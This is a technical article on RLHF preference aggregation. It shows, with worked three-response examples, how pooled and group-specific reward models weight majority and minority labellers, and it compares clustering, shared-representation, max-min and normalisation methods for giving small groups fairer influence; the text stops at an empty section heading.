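# Combining the reward models of different groups in RLHF: how groups are weighted and which groups lose

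## Group reward models and what a single pooled model does to groups

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for making a language model's answers suit the people who read them. Pretraining mainly teaches a model to continue text. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers, and RLHF turns many such picks into a training signal.

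Developers usually pool all their labellers' choices, regardless of who made them, and train a single scoring model on them, called the pooled reward model. This does no harm when labellers disagree because one of them was tired or careless, but when they want different things, the single score also determines whose preferences prevail. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call this a form of preference aggregation that fixes the trade-offs between people's values while hiding the rule behind them. The alternative is to train a group reward model for each group, only or mainly on that group's judgements, and combine the scores by an explicit rule. The possible improvement depends on what the pooled model already does to groups.

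### How RLHF works

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, which produces the reference policy. A "policy" here is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

In the second step the model produces two responses to the same prompt and a labeller marks the better one. To turn the marks into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

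P(y beats y′) = σ(κ · (u(y) − u(y′))), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here u is how much the person values each response and κ is the choice precision, which measures how reliably choices follow values. At κ = 1, a person who values one response 1 point above another picks it 73% of the time, and this rises to 95% when the gap is 3 points. The reward model r is a network that gives each response a number, and training minimises the sum, over all labelled pairs, of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). A pair adds little to this sum when the winner scores well above the loser and a lot when the order is wrong. The sum depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

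The third step trains the policy π to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy. It maximises

expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of responses that labellers compared. Without it, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, the policy drifts towards degenerate text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective has an exact solution: multiply each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With a small β, even a slight difference in reward moves a great deal of probability.

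### Two groups and three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C (for example, a long, a medium and a short summary of the same article), and two groups of people value them as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (80% of people) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Group 2 (20% of people) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Population average | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

A group's utility under a policy is the average value its members get from the policy's responses. The reference policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, so both groups start with a utility of 5/3, or about 1.67. Everyone chooses with precision κ = 1, each person supplies the same number of labels, and all three pairs of responses appear equally often.

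Members of group 1 pick A over B 73% of the time, while members of group 2 do so only 12% of the time. Group 1 provides 80% of the feedback and group 2 provides 20%. If the labels don't record which group they came from, the pooled data show only that A is chosen about 61% of the time (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.12). Chakraborty and colleagues give the general formula, in which the choice probability in pooled data is the sum of the groups' own probabilities, each multiplied by the group's share of the feedback. The pooled reward model then has to fit these mixed probabilities with one score per response.

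| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled labels | Best-fitting pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| A over C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The last two columns differ, and more data would not remove the difference. Under Bradley-Terry, 61% for A over B implies a score gap of 0.44, and 76% for B over C implies a gap of 1.14. Together they put A 1.59 points above C, which would mean that A beats C 83% of the time, but the figure in the labels is 77%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot, in general, represent a mixture of several. Chakraborty and colleagues' statement that training recovers the mixture exactly therefore holds only for a model flexible enough to match the mixture, and a scalar reward often is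 not.

Pooled labels can form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce, because scores always rank responses in a single order. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a case in which the pooled labels favour the first response over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each by two to one. Such a cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent.

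### The likeness to a Borda count

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons reaches a compromise by ranking responses as a Borda count would. A Borda count is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how it does on average against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model ranks responses in the order of their average win rates, even when the labels depend on something hidden from the model, such as who the labeller is.

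Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the model scores responses with higher win rates higher. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each response's score is zero, which makes the average win probability that the model assigns to a response equal to its average win rate in the labels. The assigned average rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

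In the example, the average win rates are 0.69 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.24 for C, so the pooled model ranks A first. With C set to zero, its fitted scores are about 1.36 for A and 1.02 for B.

Borda counts favour responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Shirali and colleagues give an extreme example with three equally large groups, in which one strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Medium length has the highest win rate but the lowest average value to the population. They found a similar disagreement in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people on buying an electric car. The Borda count ranked first an answer that each political group ranked only second or third, while the average of the groups' estimated rewards favoured a different answer. Because they selected the question,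 this result shows that the two rankings can differ on real data, but not how often they do.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Real reward models share their parameters across all responses, and Halpern and colleagues show that a fitted linear model can rank one response above another even when every labeller prefers the second. Another departure from the theorem is that many developers, according to the same survey, replace divided labels with the majority's choice before fitting. In the example, this would turn 61% for A over B into 100% and remove group 2's disagreement from the data.

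### Where the weights come from

A pooled model implicitly gives each group a welfare weight equal to its share of the labels, which may differ from its share of the population. In the example, B's average win rate is 0.57 whatever the mix of labellers, while A's rises with group 1's share of the labels and overtakes B's at about 65%. If group 1 supplied only half of the labels, the pooled model would rank B first, even though nobody's opinion had changed. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled RLHF is equivalent in its average effects to answering each query as a randomly drawn labeller would. It also argues that whoever decides who enters the labelling pool sets the weights by doing so.

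Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF on customer feedback therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who needed the information to see how to afford college.

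Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those that would suit a given group is at least proportional to one minus the group's share of the feedback, multiplied by a measure of how distinctive its preferences are. This is a worst-case kind of result, and nobody would measure its constants in practice, but it is plausible that small and unusual groups get the worst fit. Groups can also lose when they are almost as large as the others. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives an example with many groups of nearly equal size, each with its own favourite response and indifferent among the rest. If one group is larger than the others by any margin, RLHF without a KL penalty gives that group's favourite every time.

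The pooled ranking also depends on which responses are compared. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when pooled preferences form a cycle, leaving one pair out of the dataset can change which response comes first. Rankings can also change without a cycle. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. In the A/B/C example, however, no selection of pairs can put B first, because A beats B head to head and also does slightly better than B against C.

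### What the pooled labels cannot show

In the example, A has the highest average value, which could justify ranking it first. But the pooled model can't be used to check this, because a 61% preference for A over B is compatible with very different populations. Everybody might like A a little better, by 0.44 points, or, as in the example, four-fifths of people might prefer A by 1 point and the rest prefer B by 2. Halpern and colleagues show that, for any choice model in which probabilities are not proportional to differences in value, pooled choice probabilities do not determine average utility, even with only two responses.

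Once a minority's preference is clear, its strength has little effect on pooled comparisons. If group 2 valued A at −10 instead of 0, the average value of A would fall from 2.4 to 0.4, far below B's 2.0. But the share of labels for A over B would fall only from 61% to 58%, because group 2 was already choosing B nearly every time, and the pooled model would still rank A first.

The information is also hard to recover afterwards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if labels carry no names and each person may have given only one, it is impossible to sort people into groups and estimate a reward for each group. To build group reward models, the developer therefore has to record who gave which label, or at least collect several labels from the same person.

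### From the reward to the policy

The table applies the exact solution of the RLHF objective to the fitted scores. It adds two policies that always give the same response.

| Policy | Chance of A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Pooled RLHF, β = 1 | 0.51, 0.36, 0.13 | 2.25 | 1.11 | 2.02 |
| Pooled RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 | 2.97 | 0.06 | 2.39 |
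| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| Always B | 0, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the policy approaches always giving A. The population average rises from 1.67 to 2.4, which would usually be considered a success, but group 2's average falls from 1.67 to 0. A's fitted score was only a third of a point higher than B's. Always giving B would have left both groups better off than the reference policy, with a population average 0.4 lower than always giving A.

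Some of this conflict disappears if the system knows who is asking, because it could then give each group its favourite and both would get 3. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies such policies for services with user accounts. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for still wanting a single policy. The system often cannot tell which type of user it is serving, and a common standard may matter more than individual taste on questions of truth or safety. With a single policy, someone has to decide how much loss to group 2 the majority's gain can justify. A good average does not settle that, and Brodkey and colleagues note that a proven guarantee about the population's average welfare does not extend to the groups within it.

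A developer who gives up the pooled model must make several decisions that pooling made by default. The developer first decides who counts as a group and which labels train each group's reward model. Separately trained models have no common unit, so the developer must then put their scores on one scale, or a group could gain influence merely because its numbers are larger. Next, the developer chooses each group's weight and a welfare function, the rule that combines the groups' utilities into one number to maximise. The developer can then train a policy on the result, compare each group's utility with what the reference policy gave it, and may decide to guarantee every group a minimum. Labellers who know the rule may also have reason to misstate what they want, which would make the inputs to all the other steps less reliable.

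## Defining the groups and training a reward model for each

A developer has to sort the labellers into groups before training a reward model for each group. If two people with opposite tastes end up in the same group, its reward model averages their preferences, and no welfare function applied later can separate them.

### Groups by country, age or religion

The simplest method is to ask labellers about themselves and treat everyone of the same country, age band or religion as a group. These groups have names, so outsiders can check whether the labelling pool includes enough members of each, and the developer can recruit more if it doesn't.

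People from the same country often want different things from a chatbot. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Two responses expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. In every country, participants' scores clustered around the balanced position, but substantial numbers fell clearly on each side of both main dimensions. A single reward model for Brazil therefore also pools people with different preferences, and it has the same faults as one pooled across countries.

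In the earlier example, 80% of people like A best and 20% like C best. Suppose the developer groups them by region. Half the population lives in the North, where 90% like A best, and half in the South, where 70% do. Both regional reward models then rank A first. On average, A is worth 2.7 to northerners and 2.1 to southerners, while B is worth 2.0 to both. Even max-min, the welfare function that counts only the worst-off group, would choose A every time. Both regions would be better off on average than under the reference policy, but the people who like C best would get nothing.

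### Clusters and overlapping groups

The people who like C best make much the same choices in both regions. An algorithm that clusters people by their choices could find them without knowing where they live, and the developer wouldn't have to ask anyone about religion or ethnicity. But it is hard to debate publicly how much weight a cluster deserves, because clusters have no names or spokespeople, and a person may move to a different one when the developer adds data or changes the number of clusters.

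An algorithm also can't find a disagreement that the compared responses don't reveal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people prefer an answer that draws on faith and others prefer a secular one, but if every response is secular, their choices look alike. Across the 21 models they tested, a set of four sampled responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

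Assigning each person to a single group ignores that most people belong to several. A developer could define a group for every combination of categories, but five countries, two genders, four age bands and five religions make 200 combinations, so 1,500 labellers would average only seven or eight per group. Alternatively, the developer could use a person's labels in every group she belongs to, so that an Indian woman helps train both the model for India and the model for women. This keeps the groups large, but the model for women then averages over disagreements among women, and people who belong to many of the listed groups count more often in the welfare function than people who belong to one.

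### Datasets that record who gave each judgement

According to *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised fine-tuning, few datasets have the features needed to learn different people's preferences. The two best-known public ones are PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released alongside their survey.

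| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | People in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
| Amount | 68,371 scored responses in 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons |
| Form of judgement | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as 1–100 | Choice of a preferred response, with a written explanation in 44% of cases |
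| Language | English | Several |
| Source of the responses | 21 language models, sampled independently | Prompting designed to make the responses differ in values |

PRISM records more about each person. Before talking to any model, participants described their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave, and a pseudonymous ID links these answers to every rating. The dataset has about 46 ratings per person, enough to learn only a little about an individual. The UK and US samples have 300 people each, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. That leaves about 900 people for the rest of the world, too few to train a reliable reward model for most individual countries. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the overall sample skews White, Western and educated.

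PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two of them judged the same responses. If one group's ratings are lower, its members may be harder to please or may have asked harder questions. Community Alignment allows a more direct comparison, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. It is also large enough to train a reward model for a single country. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer multi-country dataset, kept only the Community Alignment prompts that participants had written themselves and still had 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil.

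Zhang and colleagues tried four standard ways of steering a model towards particular values. All four performed poorly on PRISM's original responses but improved substantially on responses generated to differ in values.

### Separate models and expectation-maximisation

When the groups are known, the developer can split the labels by group and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to each part, with the same loss as in ordinary RLHF. When they aren't known, the developer has to find the groups and fit the models at the same time. Chakraborty and colleagues do this by hard-assignment expectation-maximisation, where "hard" means that each person belongs wholly to one cluster:

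1. Start with several reward models that differ from one another.
2. For each person and each model, multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to that person's choices. Assign the person to the model with the highest product.
3. Refit each model on the choices of the people now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Suppose the procedure has already found the right models for the two groups in the A/B/C example, and a new person picks A over B, A over C, and C over B. Group 1's model gives these choices a probability of 0.73 × 0.95 × 0.12, or 0.083. Group 2's model gives them 0.12 × 0.05 × 0.73, or 0.004. The procedure assigns the person to group 1, even though choosing C over B is unlikely under that group's model.

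Collecting several labels per person makes cluster assignment much more accurate. With only one label, on A against B, 27% of group 1's members would land in the wrong cluster because they happened to pick B. With one label on each of the three pairs, the error falls to about 5%. Those figures assume perfect reward models, but in practice the models start out wrong, and the procedure can settle on a poor split that no single reassignment appears to improve.

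Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 labellers simulated by GPT-4, with prompts telling half of them to prefer one kind of answer and half another. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had assigned every labeller to the correct group. The two groups were the same size, and the algorithm was given the number of groups in advance. The test shows that the procedure can recover clearly separated groups, but real labellers may not divide so neatly.

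The evidence from real people is thin so far. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used comparisons of Reddit summaries from 21 paid labellers. The paper's method learned a vector for each labeller, grouped labellers with similar vectors into two clusters and trained a reward model for each cluster. The cluster models identified the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three are barely better than guessing, and the paper doesn't report the pooled model's accuracy on each cluster, so we can't tell which labellers gained.

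Their evidence that the clusters exist is also weak. In an eight-dimensional version, the most similar pair of labellers had a cosine similarity of 0.80 and the most opposed pair −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 labellers make 210 pairs, and random directions in eight dimensions would produce about two pairs that extreme.

### A shared representation

Separate models learn everything from scratch, including things that all groups agree on, such as that an answer should address the question. A shared representation avoids this. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the reward of person i as

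r_i(response) = θ_i · ψ(response),

where ψ turns a response and its prompt into a short list of m features, the same for everyone, and θ_i holds the weights that person i puts on them. All labels together determine ψ, and each person's own labels determine θ_i. The same formula works with one weight vector per group.

Sharing features across people can greatly reduce the number of parameters. Suppose a language model supplies 1,000 raw features for each response and there are 500 people. Training a separate linear model for each person would require 500,000 parameters. With ten shared features, the developer needs 10,000 parameters to compute the features and another 5,000 for everyone's weights. Each new person adds only ten more.

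Park and colleagues prove that the loss in value to each person depends on error in the shared features, which shrinks as the total number of labels grows, and error in the person's own weights, which shrinks only as that person provides more labels. The proof assumes that people's weight vectors spread evenly over all the features. If a feature matters only to a small minority, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies, even though that minority needs it most.

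### How many clusters

Training a model for each person may still be too costly, so Park and colleagues also analyse clustering on top of the shared features. Their objective is to choose K reward models that maximise

Σ_i max_k Σ_j log P_k(choice j of person i).

Each person belongs to the cluster whose reward model best explains their choices. The choice of K, the number of clusters, trades bias against variance. Bias is the error from giving people a model fitted partly to others with different tastes, and variance is the error from fitting too many models to too few labels.

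They bound the total loss in value by a formula with a variance term and a bias term. With n comparisons per person, the main variance term is proportional to m · K · log(n/m) / n, so doubling the number of clusters doubles it. The bias term is the square of the average discrepancy between a person's choices and those of their cluster. The discrepancy is the largest difference, for any reward model, between its fit to the person's data and its fit to the cluster's data. When people disagree, the discrepancy is largest with a single cluster, and it falls to zero with one cluster per person.

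The theorem gives an upper bound, so it explains the trade-off but doesn't give the best K. It also averages over people, which can hide a poor fit for a small group. Suppose three groups make up 60%, 38% and 2% of a population, and the developer sets K to 2. Separating the two large groups will usually improve the total fit far more than isolating the 2%, who then join whichever large cluster fits them better. Choosing K by average accuracy on held-out labels has the same weakness, because adding a third cluster for the 2% would hardly change the average.

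### Why small groups get worse models

A small group can lose whether its labels are pooled with the majority's or used to train a separate model. In a pooled model, the majority's labels outweigh the group's own. Chakraborty and colleagues showed this by changing the ratio of two simulated groups from 1:1 to 10:1. The pooled model's accuracy on the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while its accuracy on the larger group rose from 67% to 72%. Training a separate model for the small group avoids this problem, but that model has only the group's few labels to learn from.

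*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) gives a bound on the error of a linear reward model trained on one group's data. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels from that group, so if a minority supplied 1% of the labels, its bound is about ten times the majority's. The bound applies only to differences between responses that the group has judged. If its members never compared a humorous answer with a serious one, their labels don't determine how much they like humour.

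To see how this affects a trained policy, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a small experiment on film reviews with MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest reward. The simulated majority wanted positive reviews and the minority short ones. The minority's scores came near the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the data. With less data, MaxMin-RLHF still favored the minority but used a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

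The 20% figure comes from this one set-up and shouldn't serve as a general threshold. The error bound depends on the number of labels, not the percentage, and 1% of a million labels (10,000) is more than 20% of ten thousand (2,000).

### SharedRep-RLHF

Mukherjee and colleagues propose to help small groups with a shared representation. They pass features from the last layer of a language model through a shared linear layer and give each group its own weights on the result, which are non-negative and add up to one. They train the shared layer and all the groups' weights together. They then train the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty in the reward estimates.

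They compared this with separate reward models on two tasks, film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted brief answers and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, while both gave correctness a 20% weight. The table gives the minority's win rate (%) against a max-min policy trained on the true rewards, so about 50 would mean matching that ideal.

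| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The largest gain, 20 percentage points, comes from mathematics with a 5% minority. Much of it reflects an unusually bad result for separate models, which did worse there than with a 1% minority. A shortage of data can't explain that, since a 5% minority provides more data. On the reviews, the gains range from 0.8 to 7.5 points. With minorities of 15% and 20% in mathematics, separate models did better, as expected once a group has enough labels of its own.

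It's less clear why the shared version helps. Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset for every group, however small. The bound can't be literally right, because a group with no labels would have nothing to determine its weights. The experiments also had two groups and at least two shared features, so the formula could reproduce any two separate linear models and didn't force the groups to share anything. The gains probably come from how training finds its solution, or from sharing other parts of the network. The statistical argument would apply better with many groups and few shared features.

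### PAFO and the Pareto test

The most recent proposal, *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), aims to help minorities without harming the majority. It starts with a personalised reward model, which receives a learned vector for the user and some of the user's past choices. Because this model is trained on everyone's data, it mostly fits the majority, so it serves as the majority specialist. Fine-tuning a copy on the minority's preference labels produces a minority specialist. The final model starts from the minority specialist and trains on everyone's data. For each pair of responses, it learns to match both the user's choice and the score gap assigned by the specialist for that user's group. The method needs group labels only during training.

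The tests used simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users scores responses with a personal mix of ten existing reward models, and the minority is the 15 users whose choices would match those of the fewest other users. In DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five styles. The majority is the users who prefer the two most common styles (60% and 25% of users), and the minority is those who prefer the other three (5% each). The table shows how often, in percent, each model picked the response the user preferred.

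| | Pooled | Personalised, before PAFO | Extra weight on minority | Minority specialist alone | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, minority | 56.67 | 70.33 | 73.33 | 86.67 | 75.00 |
| Personal-LLM, majority | 87.88 | 89.29 | 90.12 | 74.47 | 91.06 |
| DSP, minority | 31.47 | 69.67 | 72.73 | 82.73 | 74.47 |
| DSP, majority | 78.76 | 78.40 | 76.38 | 49.41 | 78.72 |

Compared with the pooled model, PAFO raises minority accuracy by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 on DSP. Most of that gain comes from personalisation, and PAFO itself adds just under five points on each dataset. But two other personalised methods did worse than the pooled model on the Personal-LLM minority. On Personal-LLM, PAFO beats giving the minority's labels extra weight by only 1.67 points, or five of the minority's 300 test comparisons.

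A Pareto improvement makes at least one group better off and none worse off. On Personal-LLM, PAFO meets this definition for accuracy, which rises for both groups. On DSP, majority accuracy falls from 78.76 to 78.72, so PAFO is not a Pareto improvement over the pooled model by this strict definition, which Zhao and colleagues adopt. The fall is about four test comparisons out of 8,500, too few to distinguish from chance, so "no measurable loss to the majority" would be a fair description. Compared with the personalised model that PAFO builds on, accuracy rises for both groups.

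The averaging is a more serious reason for doubt. The DSP minority figure averages three styles and the majority figure averages two, so one of the five groups could have lost even if the average that includes it rose or stayed the same. A Pareto claim about all five groups would need a separate figure for each.

Accuracy also doesn't measure group utility, which depends on the responses a trained policy gives, and Zhao and colleagues trained no policy. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still misjudge how strongly a group prefers one response to another. In the A/B/C example, group 2 values the three responses at 0, 2 and 3. Suppose its reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 3. The order is right, so the model's accuracy is as high as it could be, but the model scores B almost as low as A. If the developer applies max-min to this model and a correct one for group 1, the resulting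 policy gives A half the time and C half the time. Both groups then get a utility of 1.5, although always giving B would have given each of them 2.

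## Putting the groups' rewards on a common scale

To combine two groups' reward models, a developer has to decide how many points of group 2's reward should count as much as one point of group 1's. The comparisons used to train the models don't determine this number, even if each model predicts its group's choices perfectly.

### What comparisons reveal

Comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. The constant doesn't affect which policy has the highest weighted sum, since it shifts every policy's total equally, but it can change which policy max-min chooses. In the A/B/C example, max-min chooses B. If the developer adds 5 to all of group 2's rewards, group 1 has the lower reward under every policy, so max-min chooses A, group 1's favourite.

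Comparisons also leave the scale of a group's rewards undetermined. Dong and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that people pick the response with the highest sum of value and random noise. If both the values and the noise double, the choices stay the same. Comparisons therefore determine only κ · u, the product of choice precision κ and value u. A group that labels more consistently gets larger rewards, even if it cares no more about the outcome.

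Suppose group 2's members choose with precision 3 instead of 1, perhaps because they take more care. They pick C over B 95% of the time instead of 73%, and their trained reward model gives rewards of 0, 6 and 9 instead of 0, 2 and 3. The table shows the weighted sum for each response when group 2's rewards are multiplied by k and the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

| k | A | B | C | Best response |
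|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | A |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | A and B tie |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | B |
| 9 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 | C |

The scale of a group's rewards acts as a hidden weight. At k = 3, group 2 has as much influence as if the developer had left its rewards alone and raised its share of the total weight from 20% to 43%. This would be right if its members really cared three times as much, because B would then have the highest average value. If they were only more careful, A would still be the better choice. The developer can't tell from the labels which is true, because they are the same in both cases.

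A pooled model has the opposite bias. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses pooled training for linear rewards when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then an average of people's preference vectors, with less weight on people whose choices are more predictable. The weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of a person's vector, so the influence of the most confident people levels off. The paper overstates the effect when it concludes that they drop out entirely in the limit. A developer who replaces a pooled model with a sum of raw group rewards therefore goes from discounting consistent labellers to favouring them.

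A similar problem arises when developers combine other kinds of reward. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a language model on two automatic reward signals with different numerical ranges. One signal contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the other. Normalising the sum did not help, so the paper normalised each signal before adding them.

### Estimating precision separately

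One remedy is to estimate κ and divide it out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each labeller a separate precision. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that existing methods can infer labellers' reliability together with the scores of the items they compare, but only by assuming that all labellers share the same scores. Under that assumption, labellers whose choices are closer to 50/50 must be noisier. This can separate careful from careless labellers within a group, but the assumption fails between groups that value the responses differently.

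Using such a method on the whole population could even be harmful. Some versions allow negative reliability, to catch labellers who systematically reverse the right answer. Group 2 ranks A, B and C in the opposite order to group 1, so these versions could treat group 2's members as unreliable and reverse their labels.

A developer could instead estimate each group's precision on pairs where the groups should agree, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to an arithmetic question. Dividing each group's rewards by its estimated precision would then put them on one scale. This assumes that the groups care equally about arithmetic, and that people are as careful with contested questions as with easy ones. The statistical review criticises models that make the second assumption by giving each person the same precision in all contexts.

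### Normalising the rewards

Most remedies rescale the rewards after training and don't try to find κ. They differ in what they treat as equal across groups.

**Centring on the reference policy.** The developer subtracts the average reward that each group gets from the reference policy, so that zero means "no better or worse than the reference policy on average". In the example, this removes the added 5, and max-min chooses B again. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two related methods. The first subtracts the mean of sampled rewards, and the second fixes the reward of a known response, such as "I don't know". The second method gives a non-answer the same reward for a group that urgently needs an answer as for a group that is merely curious. Neither method requires knowing how large a group's rewards should be, but centring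 alone doesn't determine that size.

**Equal range.** The developer divides each group's rewards by the gap between the rewards for its best and worst responses. This assumes that the gap matters equally to every group. Dividing corrects the error if group 2 was only more careful, but introduces one if group 2 really cared three times as much.

The range also depends on which responses are in the set. Suppose the developer adds a response D that group 1 values at 0 and group 2 finds offensive and values at −9. Group 2's range grows from 3 to 12, so its influence on the choice between A, B and C falls to a quarter of what it was, even if the policy never gives D.

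**Equal variance.** *DARC* (2026) uses this method to combine several reward models. For each prompt, it subtracts each model's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so every model's rewards vary by the same amount. In the A/B/C example, this gives the same result as equal range because the two groups' values mirror each other. The result would differ if one group had a narrow concern. Suppose both groups score 100 responses, giving 0 to those they dislike and 1 to the rest. Group 1 dislikes half of them and group 2 dislikes only one. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so after normalising, the gap between liked and disliked responses is 2 for group 1 and about 10 for group 2. Equal range would make the two gaps equal.

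Normalising separately for each prompt also distorts the rewards by exaggerating weak preferences. If group 2 hardly cares which recipe it gets, its tiny differences in reward are scaled up to the same size as those of a group with a serious allergy. Computing the standard deviation over all prompts together avoids this and gives each group more influence on the subjects it cares about most.

**Order only.** The developer can also keep only each group's ranking, for example by giving its best response 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. Precision then has no effect, as long as there are enough labels to get the order right. But this also discards the fact that group 2 likes B almost as much as C. With equal weights, all three responses would tie at 0.5, although B is worth 2 on average and the others only 1.5.

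Park and colleagues propose a different way to avoid reward units. People report a probability for each response, and the developer pools these probabilities directly. Each person's probabilities add up to one, so nobody reports on a larger scale than anyone else. Some welfare functions also give the same result no matter how each group's rewards are scaled, once the zero point is fixed.

| Method | Assumption | Who gains influence |
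|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | All groups choose with the same precision | Groups that label consistently |
| Centring on the reference policy | Gains should count from what each group already gets | Under max-min, groups that the reference policy already serves well |
| Equal range | The gap between best and worst matters equally to all | Groups with mild preferences and no extreme dislikes |
| Equal variance | The typical difference matters equally to all | Groups with mild preferences or a few narrow objections |
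| Order only | Strength of preference should not count | Groups with mild preferences |

There is little experimental evidence on which of these works best. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) compared several in a simulated maze where different types of user preferred different goals. Dividing each type's rewards by their mean was, in the paper's word, "catastrophic", probably because the mean depends on the arbitrary constant and can be close to zero or negative. Dividing by the maximum worked reasonably well, and a method based on preference probabilities worked best. The test measured how often the system reached the right goal for each user, so it provides little evidence on how to divide influence between users who must share one policy.

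Each assumption is open to dispute, so it helps to know when the choice of normalisation matters. In the example, A remains best until group 2's rewards are doubled, and C becomes best only when they are multiplied by more than eight. If a developer has good reason to think the right multiplier is between 0.5 and 1.5, A wins anywhere in that range. If the multiplier could be 3, the choice of normalisation decides which response wins.

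### Ratings and measured strength of preference

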